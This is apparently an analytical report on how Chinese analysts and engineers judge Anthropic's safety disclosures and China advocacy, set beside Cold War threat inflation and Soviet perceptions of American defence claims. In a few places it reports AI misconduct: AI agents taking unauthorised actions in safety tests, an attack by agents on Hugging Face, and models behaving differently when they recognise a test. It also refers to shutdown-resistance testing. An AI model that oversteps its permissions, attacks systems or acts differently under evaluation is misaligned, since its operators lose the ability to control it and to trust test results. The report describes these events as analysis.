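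The researchers' most interesting argument is that investors could take Anthropic's figures on self-improving AI as proof of technical leadership, though the company offered them as a warning. Anthropic reported, for example, that by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code added to the company's own software. Safety disclosures in general have this problem, because a company that reports that its model is dangerously good at hacking is also telling investors how capable the model is. Because such an admission may not hurt the company at all, it is less believable than one that clearly does.

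The researchers' evidence about motive is uneven. Anthropic filed for its share listing on 1 June, about a week after raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and published its report three days later. The timing fits a marketing campaign, but Anthropic publishes so much that something was bound to appear near the filing. The researchers also contrasted the proposal with 2023, when Amodei did not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. But someone could reasonably think a pause was unnecessary in 2023 and became necessary once AI was writing most of a leading laboratory's code.

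Their better point was that Anthropic's call for restraint had so far required no sacrifice from the company. Anthropic had expressed only a vague willingness to slow down itself, and it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after its report. The release broke no promise, because Anthropic had said that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one.

Anthropic's work for American intelligence is probably the best reason Chinese researchers and analysts have to doubt the companies. They cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency (NSA) to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Chinese readers who wondered whether American agencies would use the model for attacks could take the report as evidence that they would.

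The researchers also argued that the limits Anthropic set for the Pentagon mainly protect Americans. That argument is clearly true of the limit on mass domestic surveillance but less convincing for the limit on fully autonomous weapons, because American forces would presumably use those weapons mostly against people abroad.

### The missing chip lobbying

In the whole report, the Fudan researchers did not mention Anthropic's campaign for chip controls, its distillation accusations or its ban on Chinese-owned customers. They came closest when they warned that corporate calls for a pause could become "instruments of geopolitical competition".

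The researchers based their distrust of Anthropic's safety work on the share listing, the NSA work and the narrow limits, which they could have cited even if Anthropic had never mentioned chips. This counts against the simplest claim about advocacy, that Chinese readers distrust the safety work because the company campaigns against China. The researchers also borrowed heavily from Western critics, including David Sacks, Sam Altman and the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, so Anthropic's reputation in China depends partly on what its opponents at home say about it.

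The omission isn't conclusive, because Chinese analysts knew about the lobbying. Fudan's analysis of the May summit had discussed the 2028 paper. According to ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, WeChat accounts had translated an interview with Amodei in full, including his views on export controls. The researchers may have thought the lobbying too familiar to mention, or irrelevant to a pause. They may also have judged that a charge of greed, which many Americans make too, would persuade more people than a complaint about Anthropic's treatment of China.

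Other work from the same centre suggests that the lobbying really did matter less to them. In an August interview on chip policy, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), the centre's deputy director, Cai Cuihong, described Anthropic as a company that puts more weight on the safety of frontier models and thinks America's strategic advantage should come before short-term revenue. Anthropic would probably accept that description. Cai thinks American companies and politicians agree that China is the main competitor and differ only over how to compete. Anyone who believes this would learn little about American intentions from one company's lobbying.

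Chinese analysts were also cynical about Nvidia, although it wants to sell chips to China. In a newspaper article that August, *The White House Convenes the AI Companies*, Yao Xu (2026) wrote that Anthropic was using safety to build a "closed-source moat" around itself, and that Nvidia promoted open models "to sell more shovels". If lobbying against China were the main cause of this cynicism, they should have viewed Nvidia more favourably.

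Some of the suspicion concerns American technology companies in general. In *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, Lu analysed an essay from the *Beijing Cultural Review*, an influential platform for liberal intellectuals. The essay contrasted DeepSeek's rise with an AI industry long dominated by America's "monopolistic" technology companies. Jeffrey Ding, who published Lu's analysis in a newsletter, thought some of the essay's comparisons were too crude.

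### Dong Ting's case for verification

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing came much closer to saying that advocacy weakens disclosure. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argued that terms such as "safety case" and "responsible scaling" had become tools of industrial policy that gave export controls "a respectable name". When people use the same words to describe a real danger and to justify shutting out a competitor, Dong wrote, it is hard to tell the two purposes apart. This is the case in the earlier worked example where the official starts to read the system card as advertising.

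But Dong was criticising what Washington calls AI safety governance, and did not cite companies' lobbying as an example. Dong objected that American institutions wrote most of the standards for judging American models, and that access to Mythos followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. The complaint about access is hard to dismiss, because Anthropic's ownership rule excludes Chinese companies however carefully they behave.

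Dong's article proposes, as a remedy, evidence that a rival can check, including tests that outsiders can repeat and records that show any tampering. It does not ask American companies to stop lobbying. One simple tool for this kind of evidence is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anybody alters the file. A developer could give outsiders the hash of its test logs immediately and show the logs to inspectors later. The inspectors could then confirm that nobody had edited the logs after the developer shared the hash, but not that the tests were good.

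Dong applied the same standard to China, conceding that Washington has little reason to be reassured by safety pledges it can't verify. Dong also acknowledged that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and that the two countries would still argue about where to draw red lines. If Dong is right, advocacy makes unverified disclosures less convincing, but they would not have been very convincing even without it.

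Independent evaluators would not satisfy every Chinese reader either. Zhou (2026), in the newsletter essay *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, questioned whether METR and similar organisations are independent enough, because some early investors in Anthropic also fund AI safety research. Shared donors are weak evidence that an evaluator softens its findings. Zhou had a stronger example in a partnership that Anthropic announced on 18 September with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity to evaluate models, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has two reasons not to upset a leading developer.

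Other Tsinghua analysts blamed Washington and did not mention the companies. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao Qian complained about US export controls, investment restrictions and talk of "winning the AI race". Xiao wrote that essay before the May summit, and by September was telling the *Global Times* that Amodei wanted restrictions on China for commercial reasons. Amodei's essay may have changed Xiao's view of Anthropic, but the shift is weak evidence of that because the newspaper was asking about Amodei.

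### Which disclosures Chinese readers believe

Chinese analysts and specialists did use Western safety disclosures as evidence when the news was bad.

| Disclosure | Publisher | How Chinese readers used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during safety tests | UK AI Security Institute | Dong and Yao Xu cited them to show that capable agents are hard to control |
| Thousands of software flaws that Mythos could find and exploit | Anthropic | Yao Xu cited them to show that the risks are no longer hypothetical |
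| The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Security specialists drew lessons for Chinese companies |
| The risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons | *International AI Safety Report* | Xiao gave it as a reason for the two countries to cooperate |

On 26 August OpenAI published a report on the Hugging Face incident, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. Both came with Chinese translations, according to ChinaTalk's review of the Chinese reaction. Three days later *Science and Technology Daily*, the ministry newspaper that had mocked Anthropic's 2028 paper, ran a neutral, technical account that drew heavily on both reports. In another article in the same newspaper, Huang Wenhong, who works at a research institute under the industry ministry, advised treating every AI agent as a potential insider threat.

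Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, commented on the incident in July. He was most worried by the agents' persistence, because agents, unlike human hackers, don't get tired after a few hundred failures. He also asked for more rigorous incident disclosures that separate confirmed facts from speculation, which suggests he expects to use them.

The analysts were warier of reassuring claims. When Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model, the Fudan researchers attributed this claim to the company and said that technical safety is not absolute security. None of these analysts cited a favourable test result as a reason to feel safer.

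Yao Xu's wording on Mythos also changed between June and August. The Fudan report in June described Anthropic as "claiming" that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. In August, Yao Xu wrote that the company's tests "showed" the model could find and exploit them. A translator may have chosen those words. But the Hugging Face attack and the British findings had come out in the meantime, and 17 of the 19 British cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. This outside evidence may have made the company's own account more believable.

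Chinese readers believe bad news more readily, perhaps because damaging admissions are hard to fake, and perhaps also because they are convenient for people who want to show that American AI is dangerous. After the Hugging Face attack, some Chinese outlets boasted that a Chinese model had defended the company, although the company seems to have used it mostly to investigate afterwards. A good test of these explanations would be whether the same analysts accept an equally well-documented report that an American model is safe.

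Chinese readers may also want reassurance about different dangers. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI that did not mention human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). His greatest concern was damage to social stability from deepfakes and influence operations, followed by cyberthreats. Someone with those priorities would learn little from a test of whether a model resists being switched off, even if they fully trusted the company.

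This gap may be narrowing. According to the notes to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), a discussion between two American specialists on Chinese technology, China's safety community has shifted its focus from bias and deepfakes towards weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The notes also point out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". So in Chinese, a company that publishes safety tests and lobbies on national security can seem to be doing two versions of the same thing.

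### Two engineers

Liu Shengyu works at DeepSeek on kernels, the low-level code that makes AI models run efficiently on chips. In a blog post in mid-September 2026, he predicted that AI would write kernels as well as he did within a year. He kept working because he believed other companies would develop such models whatever he did, and similar reasoning keeps American developers racing. Liu feared that a few companies would reserve the best AI for a tiny elite. He didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply AI openly and cheaply, and he compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

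Zhang called the comparison abhorrent but thought Liu probably saw it as a fair reply to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system. In the passages Zhang translated, however, Liu complained about who would have access to AI and did not mention chip controls. The post had more than 100,000 views within two days, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. Liu then wrote that he had not set out to discuss how unlikeable Anthropic was and that the opinions were his own.

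Readers' comments overwhelmingly supported Liu, and some went further. One called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism. Zhang concluded that Chinese technologists, who have had the closest contact with American AI researchers, were starting to think the Americans were motivated only by anti-Chinese ideology. Zhang says Beijing's policy analysts tend to make the opposite mistake and overlook sincere belief. If both descriptions are right, analysts discount Anthropic's warnings as marketing, while engineers think its hostility is sincere.

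The clearest evidence that advocacy changed a Chinese researcher's behaviour is a resignation from Anthropic. The physicist Yao Shunyu joined the company in October 2024 and resigned on 19 September 2025. (Tencent employs a different AI researcher of the same name, as Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) notes.) *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao, 2025) attributes about 40 per cent of the decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". Yao did not explain most of the other reasons because they involved confidential information.

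Yao Shunyu had worked on Claude for a year before resigning, and so knew Anthropic from more than hostile newspapers. Yao wrote that most people at the company would probably disagree with the statement, and still described Anthropic as one of the best places for physicists to start in AI research. The advocacy made Yao unwilling to stay, but nothing in the post suggests that it lowered Yao's opinion of Anthropic's technical work or safety tests. Yao then joined Google DeepMind, another American developer, so the resignation wasn't a rejection of American AI.

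Departures like this could weaken reassurance in a way that system cards would not reveal. Chinese researchers at American companies can tell friends and former colleagues what the safety work is really like. If they leave because of what their company says about China, the company loses some of the people Chinese engineers would be most likely to believe.

### Chinese views of the Pentagon dispute

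Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms within days of accusing three Chinese companies of distillation, and Chinese social media users mostly enjoyed the irony when it was punished. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* translated two columns from the news site Guancha that drew more interesting conclusions. One focused on Anthropic's disclosure that it had traced accounts to individual Chinese researchers. The columnist believed the disclosure and used it to argue against closed models, reasoning that a company that can identify its users can also watch and punish them.

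The other column argued that Anthropic was consistent, because its complaint about distillation and its refusal to the Pentagon both came from Amodei's fear of powerful AI without constraints in anybody's hands. The columnist acknowledged that Anthropic had contributed to America's narrative of competition with China, but did not think hostility to any country was its starting point. A Chinese reader can evidently know about the advocacy and still believe the company's concern for safety is sincere.

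Other commentators thought Anthropic had helped cause its own trouble. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) reviewed Chinese articles on the dispute and found several versions of this argument. Companies that tell Washington AI is vital to national security strengthen the government's claim to control it. Their own safety limits then become harder to defend, and foreigners have less reason to rely on them. Advocacy could plausibly weaken a safety promise in this way even if everyone believes the company means it.

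Some commentators supported the argument by citing a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the company dropped a commitment to pause training whenever its models reached set danger thresholds. The commentators took this as evidence that state priorities always override company ethics. That inference is too strong, since commercial competition could also explain the change. But when a company loosens a published promise, foreign readers have good reason to trust its later promises less.

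### How much these writings can show

Viral posts are a poor sample of engineers' opinions. People share Liu's comparison with Hitler because it is shocking, and English-language newsletters are more likely to translate it than a dull post about evaluation methods. There seems to be no public survey of how far Chinese AI specialists believe American companies' safety reports.

Censorship also distorts the record. Liu broke off a description of a communist future because he worried that the post would not get past the censors. Praising Anthropic, which calls China's government authoritarian, might carry the same risk, but criticising it does not. The lack of enthusiastic Chinese praise for Anthropic's safety work is therefore weak evidence that nobody admires it.

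University analysts may be writing partly for officials or for foreigners. The Fudan centre publishes English versions of its articles, and Xiao and colleagues work at a Tsinghua centre that has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with Brookings since 2019. These talks give them a reason to sound constructive in public. But Xiao reported that many experts on both sides of such talks privately have similar worries about where AI is going. If so, Chinese specialists may take the dangers described in American disclosures more seriously than their published criticism of the companies suggests.

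### Readers outside China and the United States

Readers in other countries don't necessarily see the quarrel with China as a reason to doubt safety disclosures. The British think tank Chatham House complained in *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) that Washington and Beijing had spent a week in July "arguing about whose models we should use", when it thought the more important news was what a model had done at Hugging Face. In this view, the rivalry distracted people from a safety failure but didn't make the reports of it less believable.

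Many governments may care more about whether they can depend on American AI at all. A good system card would not help a government that feared suddenly losing access to the model. The Sinica Podcast notes suggest that limiting access to American frontier models while Chinese open-weight models circulate freely strengthens the case for "AI sovereignty", the idea that a country should control its own AI. Cai advised China to offer its models to countries such as France and Japan as a way for them to depend less on any single supplier.

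Anthropic's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons might slightly reassure Beijing, but it worried some readers in Taiwan. The defence analyst Pei-Shiue Hsieh feared that the refusal could spread to other American companies and leave China with an overwhelming military advantage, according to ChinaTalk. Another Taiwanese writer was more troubled by the Pentagon's response, and asked who would dare to refuse the military if the government could label a company a security threat. An American company that tries to reassure Beijing by limiting military uses of its models may therefore alarm people who rely on American protection from China.

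## Defence-industry threat claims in the Cold War and Soviet perceptions

Outsiders cannot read the Chinese government's private assessments of American AI companies, but historians have similar evidence for the Soviet Union. Former Soviet officials gave long interviews as the Cold War ended, and some records of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, are now open. Americans spent decades warning one another about Soviet weapons, and some of those who gave the warnings gained from higher military spending. Chinese critics also make the Cold War comparison, as when the *Global Times* called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook".

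### Threat inflation

The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would support, according to the Cato Institute's *High Anxiety*. Because the definition requires an attempt, it excludes people who honestly overestimate a danger. A historian who wants to show that someone inflated a threat needs evidence of motive, which is as hard to find for generals as for AI executives.

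In a book on American foreign policy, Thrall and Cramer compare four explanations for why governments exaggerate threats. Realists think they do so because they cannot be sure what a rival will do. Others blame domestic politics, the psychology of judging danger, or shared ideas about who counts as an enemy. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* favours domestic politics, on the grounds that a few organisations gain a lot from an ambitious foreign policy and work hard to promote it, while the costs are spread so thinly that hardly anyone organises against it. Cato is a libertarian think tank that wants a smaller military, so it has a reason to find threats inflated.

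### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because an air force can never get its whole fleet into the air at once, American analysts assumed a total of up to 40. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a declassified history, the ten were probably all the Bisons that existed, which would make the analysts' upper estimate four times the actual number.

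Air Force experts then projected that the Soviet fleet would grow from about 50 heavy bombers to 800 by 1961, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 of another heavy bomber, the Bear, in service. In 1954, before the air show, American analysts had expected it to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. Their later estimates were less accurate because the Soviet government had arranged the new evidence they received.

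The campaign for more American bombers began before the air show. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, reports that in 1948 a presidential commission asked for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable. According to another Weapons and Warfare article, the Air Force's chief of staff gave senators alarming testimony about the Bison in early 1956, and the Eisenhower administration had to speed up production of the B-52 bomber. Four Democratic senators who wanted to be president, including John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, made defence policy a campaign issue.

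American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet bases in 1956 and found no large bomber fleet. But the flights were secret, so the CIA couldn't explain why it had lowered its bomber estimates, and some members of Congress suspected political motives.

### The missile gap

A similar scare followed over intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The table shows how American estimates of Soviet strength in 1961 fell.

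| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBMs expected or believed to exist in 1961 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1959 | Head of Air Force intelligence | 250, with 185 on launchers |
| February 1960 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 140 to 200 on launchers |
| June 1961 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 launchers |
| September 1961 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 10 to 25 launchers |

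The real number was a handful. According to the State Department's declassified text of the September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the low end of the estimated range allowed for the possibility that the Soviet Union could fire only a token salvo from a few launchers.

The early figures were so high partly because analysts had little to count. They based their 1960 forecast partly on calculations of how many missiles Soviet planners would need, according to a *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department. Another estimate published by the department shows that later that year analysts still could not positively identify any operational launch site beyond the known test range. They were therefore estimating what they would have built themselves in the Soviet position.

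People who warned of a large Soviet missile force were right that one was coming, but they greatly overestimated its size and how quickly it would grow. In September 1961 the Soviet Union already had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. Its intercontinental force also grew quickly. According to a later State Department document, American analysts put it at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964, still far below the Air Force intelligence chief's forecast of 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963.

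### Who exaggerated

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, helped create the belief in a missile gap by boasting about missiles he did not have. President Eisenhower knew from U-2 photographs that Khrushchev was lying but would not show the evidence to political opponents, according to Weapons and Warfare. Eisenhower still tried to reassure the public, but people did not believe him. In January 1961 he told Congress that the bomber gap "was always a fiction" and that the missile gap seemed to be another, in a speech quoted by MiGFlug's *The M-4 Bison*. AI companies that redact safety results may also struggle to reassure the public while withholding evidence.

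Khrushchev's boasts also make Soviet reactions hard to interpret. He could hardly complain that Americans were exaggerating his missile force without admitting that he had exaggerated it first. So even if the Soviets did not protest, the American claims may still have done harm.

US Air Force officers, who wanted more weapons, did the most to inflate estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles. The military writer Gresham writes that the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and missiles, pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the United States eventually built. Politicians used the supposed bomber and missile gaps against Eisenhower, and newspaper columnists such as Joseph Alsop popularised them.

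Manufacturers profited from both scares but seem to have done less to start them. According to Weapons and Warfare, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile programme, did not help spread the alarm, although it eased his budget constraints. The surviving evidence may understate the companies' role, because government archives hold officers' forecasts but few records of private lobbying.

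Rosen (1973), in *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex*, traces the modern idea that arms makers and the armed forces together shape policy to the sociologist C. Wright Mills in 1956, and its popularity to Eisenhower's farewell address in 1961. Soviet writers later made great use of the phrase "military-industrial complex".

### Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger

In 1976 George Bush, then head of the CIA, let a group of outside experts compete with the agency's own analysts. The group, known as Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, argued that the Soviet Union wanted nuclear superiority and that its leaders saw nuclear weapons as a means of coercion. Officials had picked its members because they were known for taking "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

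Three of them, Pipes, Paul Nitze and William Van Cleave, also helped lead the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for stronger defences. In its manifesto, the group called "the Soviet drive for dominance based upon an unparalleled military buildup" the main threat to world peace (Los Angeles Times, 1993). Tarun Chhabra's claim that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" sounds similar.

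The committee had some ties to industry. One co-chairman, David Packard, had co-founded the electronics company Hewlett-Packard. But its best-known members were professors and former officials, and critics of Team B complained more about how Bush's officials chose the experts than about who paid them. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, a hostile profile, one critic thought the panel was certain to fail because all its members had made careers of viewing the Soviet Union with alarm. A panel chosen this way can exaggerate a threat even if nobody pays its members to do so.

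In *Team B* (1986), Pipes, the group's leader, answered the charge that the military "cries wolf" whenever Congress discusses its budget. He wrote that nobody accuses a doctor who diagnoses a fatal illness of wishing the patient ill, and that a statement about Soviet aims is likewise true or false whatever its author's motive. This is a fair defence of a professor but a weaker one of a company, which, like a doctor who also sells the treatment, can profit from the diagnosis.

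Team B's record is mixed. It forecast 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, and the Soviet Union had deployed only 235 by then, according to POGO's *It's Time to Bench Team B*. But the Senate Intelligence Committee considered the outside review of the estimates legitimate and some of Team B's criticisms valid. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of the report and argued that American analysts still make some of the mistakes it identified, such as looking at each of a rival's weapons programmes in isolation.

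Interviews with former Soviet officials later settled part of the dispute. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a doctoral thesis by a former US government analyst, compares their testimony with American assessments. The officials acknowledged that Moscow had sought nuclear superiority, as Team B said, but they saw it mainly as a way to be safe. Informed military leaders did not think anyone could win a nuclear war in a meaningful sense. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya 2009) discusses a Pentagon study based on the same interviews and describes a 1972 exercise in which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, trembled when asked to push a button and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise.

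Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary from 1981 to 1987, told the Los Angeles Times that one should always use worst-case analysis in defence because "you can't afford to be wrong." Soviet planners also used worst-case analysis, which worsened the security dilemma.

### What Soviet leaders feared

Nearly all the former officials whom Hines interviewed said they had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. The reasons they gave most often concerned weapons and official doctrine:

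- the accuracy of American missiles, and their ability to carry several warheads aimed at different targets
- American missile silos that looked too poorly protected to survive a Soviet attack, which suggested that Washington meant to fire the missiles first
- the many short-range nuclear weapons in Europe, and the new missiles of the early 1980s that could hit Soviet command centres with very little warning
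- Washington's refusal to promise that it would never use nuclear weapons first
- Presidential Directive 59, a set of instructions for nuclear targeting issued under President Carter.

The list does not include contractors' speeches or advertisements. This is only moderate evidence, because Hines was asking soldiers and weapons specialists about strategy, and they may not have thought to mention them. But Soviet intelligence was interested in American weapons developers. Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet arms industry, insisted that it had learned the name of the MX missile from American research circles possibly as early as 1963, years before the programme that Hines knew about. He may have misremembered the date, but he was describing an effort to learn what the Americans were building.

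Official American statements affected Soviet perceptions when they seemed to match the weapons. American officials hoped to strengthen deterrence by leaking the essence of Directive 59, so that Soviet leaders would know the United States could strike what they valued most, including their hold on power. Soviet officials instead saw a plan to kill their leadership in a surprise attack, and found it more frightening because the new missiles seemed able to carry it out.

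Washington had also declared many times that its nuclear forces were for deterrence, and the Soviet officials hadn't believed that either. This is probably the most useful Cold War evidence on reassurance. The American government's weapons were enough to undermine its reassuring statements, regardless of what its contractors said.

Surviving Politburo records show a similar interest in deployments. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Session of Politburo of CC CPSU* (1983) records a meeting on how to respond to the West's decision to place new nuclear missiles in Europe.

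Hines also concluded that American actions and statements had rather little effect on the size of the Soviet build-up. Soviet designers copied American technology, but the number of weapons depended heavily on the Soviet arms industry, which wanted to keep its factories busy. At one point it was developing 12 types of ICBM. One general told Hines that when Dmitrii Ustinov, a leading figure in the industry, became defence minister in 1976, the armed forces realised that they "had been taken over by the enemy". Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely convinced that industry had so much power. If Hines was right, American analysts inferred aggressive intentions from the huge number of weapons, when part of the explanation was that factory managers didn't want to lay people off.

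### How Soviet specialists saw American business

Marxist doctrine gave Soviet officials a ready explanation of American policy. Under Stalin, Party writers described the United States as the property of a small group of Wall Street financiers who controlled the government, the press and foreign policy. Later orthodox writers focused on the "military-industrial complex", arguing that military orders kept the whole capitalist economy going and that American business in general therefore wanted tension with Moscow. Anyone who held this view had little reason to separate what a company wanted from what Washington did.

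Specialists at the Institute of the USA and Canada, which the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up in 1967, came to disagree with part of this. Its director, Georgi Arbatov, had direct access to Soviet leaders, according to the CIA's *Institute for the USA*. Schwartz (1980), in *Soviet Perceptions of the United States*, studied what the institute published from 1970 to 1976. Arbatov noted that only about 50 of America's 500 largest corporations were connected with military matters. The rest suffered from the inflation and taxes that came with the Vietnam War. He therefore argued that most big American companies now had an interest in a smaller arms race.

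This was an advance, since Arbatov's readers could now distinguish a missile maker from a car maker. But he still explained American policy largely by what businesses wanted. He named discontented business circles as one of the chief reasons President Johnson gave up plans to escalate the war in 1968 and did not run again. Arbatov was not a strict economic determinist, since he thought poor relations between states could drive military spending even when it hurt the economy. Still, the specialists had revised their view of which policy American business favoured more than their view of how much power it had. Chinese analysts who explain Anthropic's advocacy purely by profit may likewise be giving commercial interests too much weight.

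Schwartz used public writings, which had to follow the Party's line and may not show what leaders believed. The institute also had an audience in the United States. Phillips (1982), in *Unmasking Moscow's "Institute of the U.S.A."*, warned that it was run by the Communist Party and that its director, Arbatov, had become a favourite of the American press. Phillips worked for the conservative Heritage Foundation and was hostile to Arbatov, but the warning was reasonable, because an institute that wanted to encourage détente had a reason to tell Americans that their business leaders favoured it. The institute's journal also never dropped the older theme. Its August 1983 issue carried an article on the foreign expansion of America's "military-industrial monopolies", according to the contents list in JPRS's *USSR Report* (1983), a US government translation series.

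### Whether hostile talk hurt moderates in Moscow

Schwartz pointed out that if moderate views of America were gaining support in Moscow, Washington might want a "strategy of reassurance" that avoided discrediting those views. By the same reasoning, alarmist Americans could have undermined the arguments that Soviet supporters of arms control made at home, though there is little evidence that this happened.

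According to Pipes, when the press reported on Team B, *Pravda* and the Soviet military's newspaper, *Red Star*, presented it as another attempt by American hawks to wreck détente and raise defence spending. In mid-January 1977, Brezhnev dismissed the "noisy and idle talk" and denied that the Soviet Union wanted the ability to strike first. The two governments kept negotiating and signed the SALT II arms treaty in 1979.

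When advocates of restraint lost arguments in Moscow, Hines's witnesses usually blamed other Soviet officials. Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, overruled much of the technical advice he received and favoured having many missiles over having missiles that could survive an attack. Advocates of restraint also won sometimes. Brezhnev relied heavily on Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who supported arms control. The personalities of Soviet officials and the country's arms factories influenced these outcomes more than American companies' statements did.

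Soviet leaders had one good reason to follow hostile American arguments: the people making them might come to power. Pipes joined President Reagan's National Security Council staff in 1981, four years after Brezhnev called the talk about Team B tiresome. The Wilson Center Digital Archive holds a record of a Politburo discussion that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's United Nations speech of December 1988. In it, the speaker, apparently Gorbachev, described an influential American view that credited American power for the changes in Soviet policy. He worried that this view would become the basis of the next administration's policy and encourage the arms race, and he was following the debate "very closely".

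Chinese officials could read an AI company's essays in the same way, even if they cared only about the US government's actions.

### How far the comparison holds

Arms makers did not publish safety findings about their own weapons, so the Cold War offers no direct evidence on whether a company's hostile advocacy makes its disclosures less believable. Soviet testimony does suggest that such advocacy influenced the Soviet government much less than missiles and official doctrine did.

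AI companies may matter more to foreign officials than defence contractors did. A contractor that built bombers had no say in whether the Air Force used them. Anthropic and OpenAI decide what to train, whom to serve and what to disclose, so a foreign official has more reason to care about their intentions. AI is also harder to observe. Soviet officials could study American silos in satellite photographs and draw their own conclusions, mistaken or not. Chinese officials can estimate how many chips a data centre holds but cannot tell what the model inside it is for, so they may rely more on what companies say.

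AI companies sell mainly to civilians, but this may not make them seem less threatening than arms makers. The Soviet Union built the Buran, a copy of the American Space Shuttle, over its own Defence Ministry's objections because it wrongly assumed the Shuttle was a military system. Chinese officials have better grounds for suspicion, since the Pentagon does use commercial AI models. Arbatov's distinction between military and civilian firms would not help them much, because Anthropic earns most of its money from civilians but takes a harder line on China than many companies do.

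Chinese analysts can read American debates within hours of publication, and AI translation makes this easier. The difference from the Cold War is smaller than it seems, since Brezhnev was answering American press reports within weeks. Greater access also doesn't guarantee better understanding. Arbatov's colleagues read American sources closely, and some visited the United States, but they still overrated the political power of American businessmen.

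Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles suggest that safety disclosures could themselves encourage a rival to arm. He wanted to make the Soviet Union look strong, and in doing so he helped Americans who wanted more missiles. When an AI company reports that its model is exceptionally good at hacking, it means to warn people, but officials in a rival country may read the report as a claim of strength and ask for money to match it. Spy satellites eventually exposed Khrushchev's exaggeration, but an accurate report about a dangerous model would not be discredited in that way.

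Direct contact between rivals may do more to correct such misreadings than published statements. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff for much of the 1980s, said that meeting American generals late in the decade changed his mind about them, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents. He concluded that each side had badly misread the other's intentions. Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy at the same time, so the meetings were probably not the only reason Akhromeev changed his mind. But they gave him a chance to question the generals he had been planning against. Chinese engineers have less chance to question an American AI company that will not sell to their employers.
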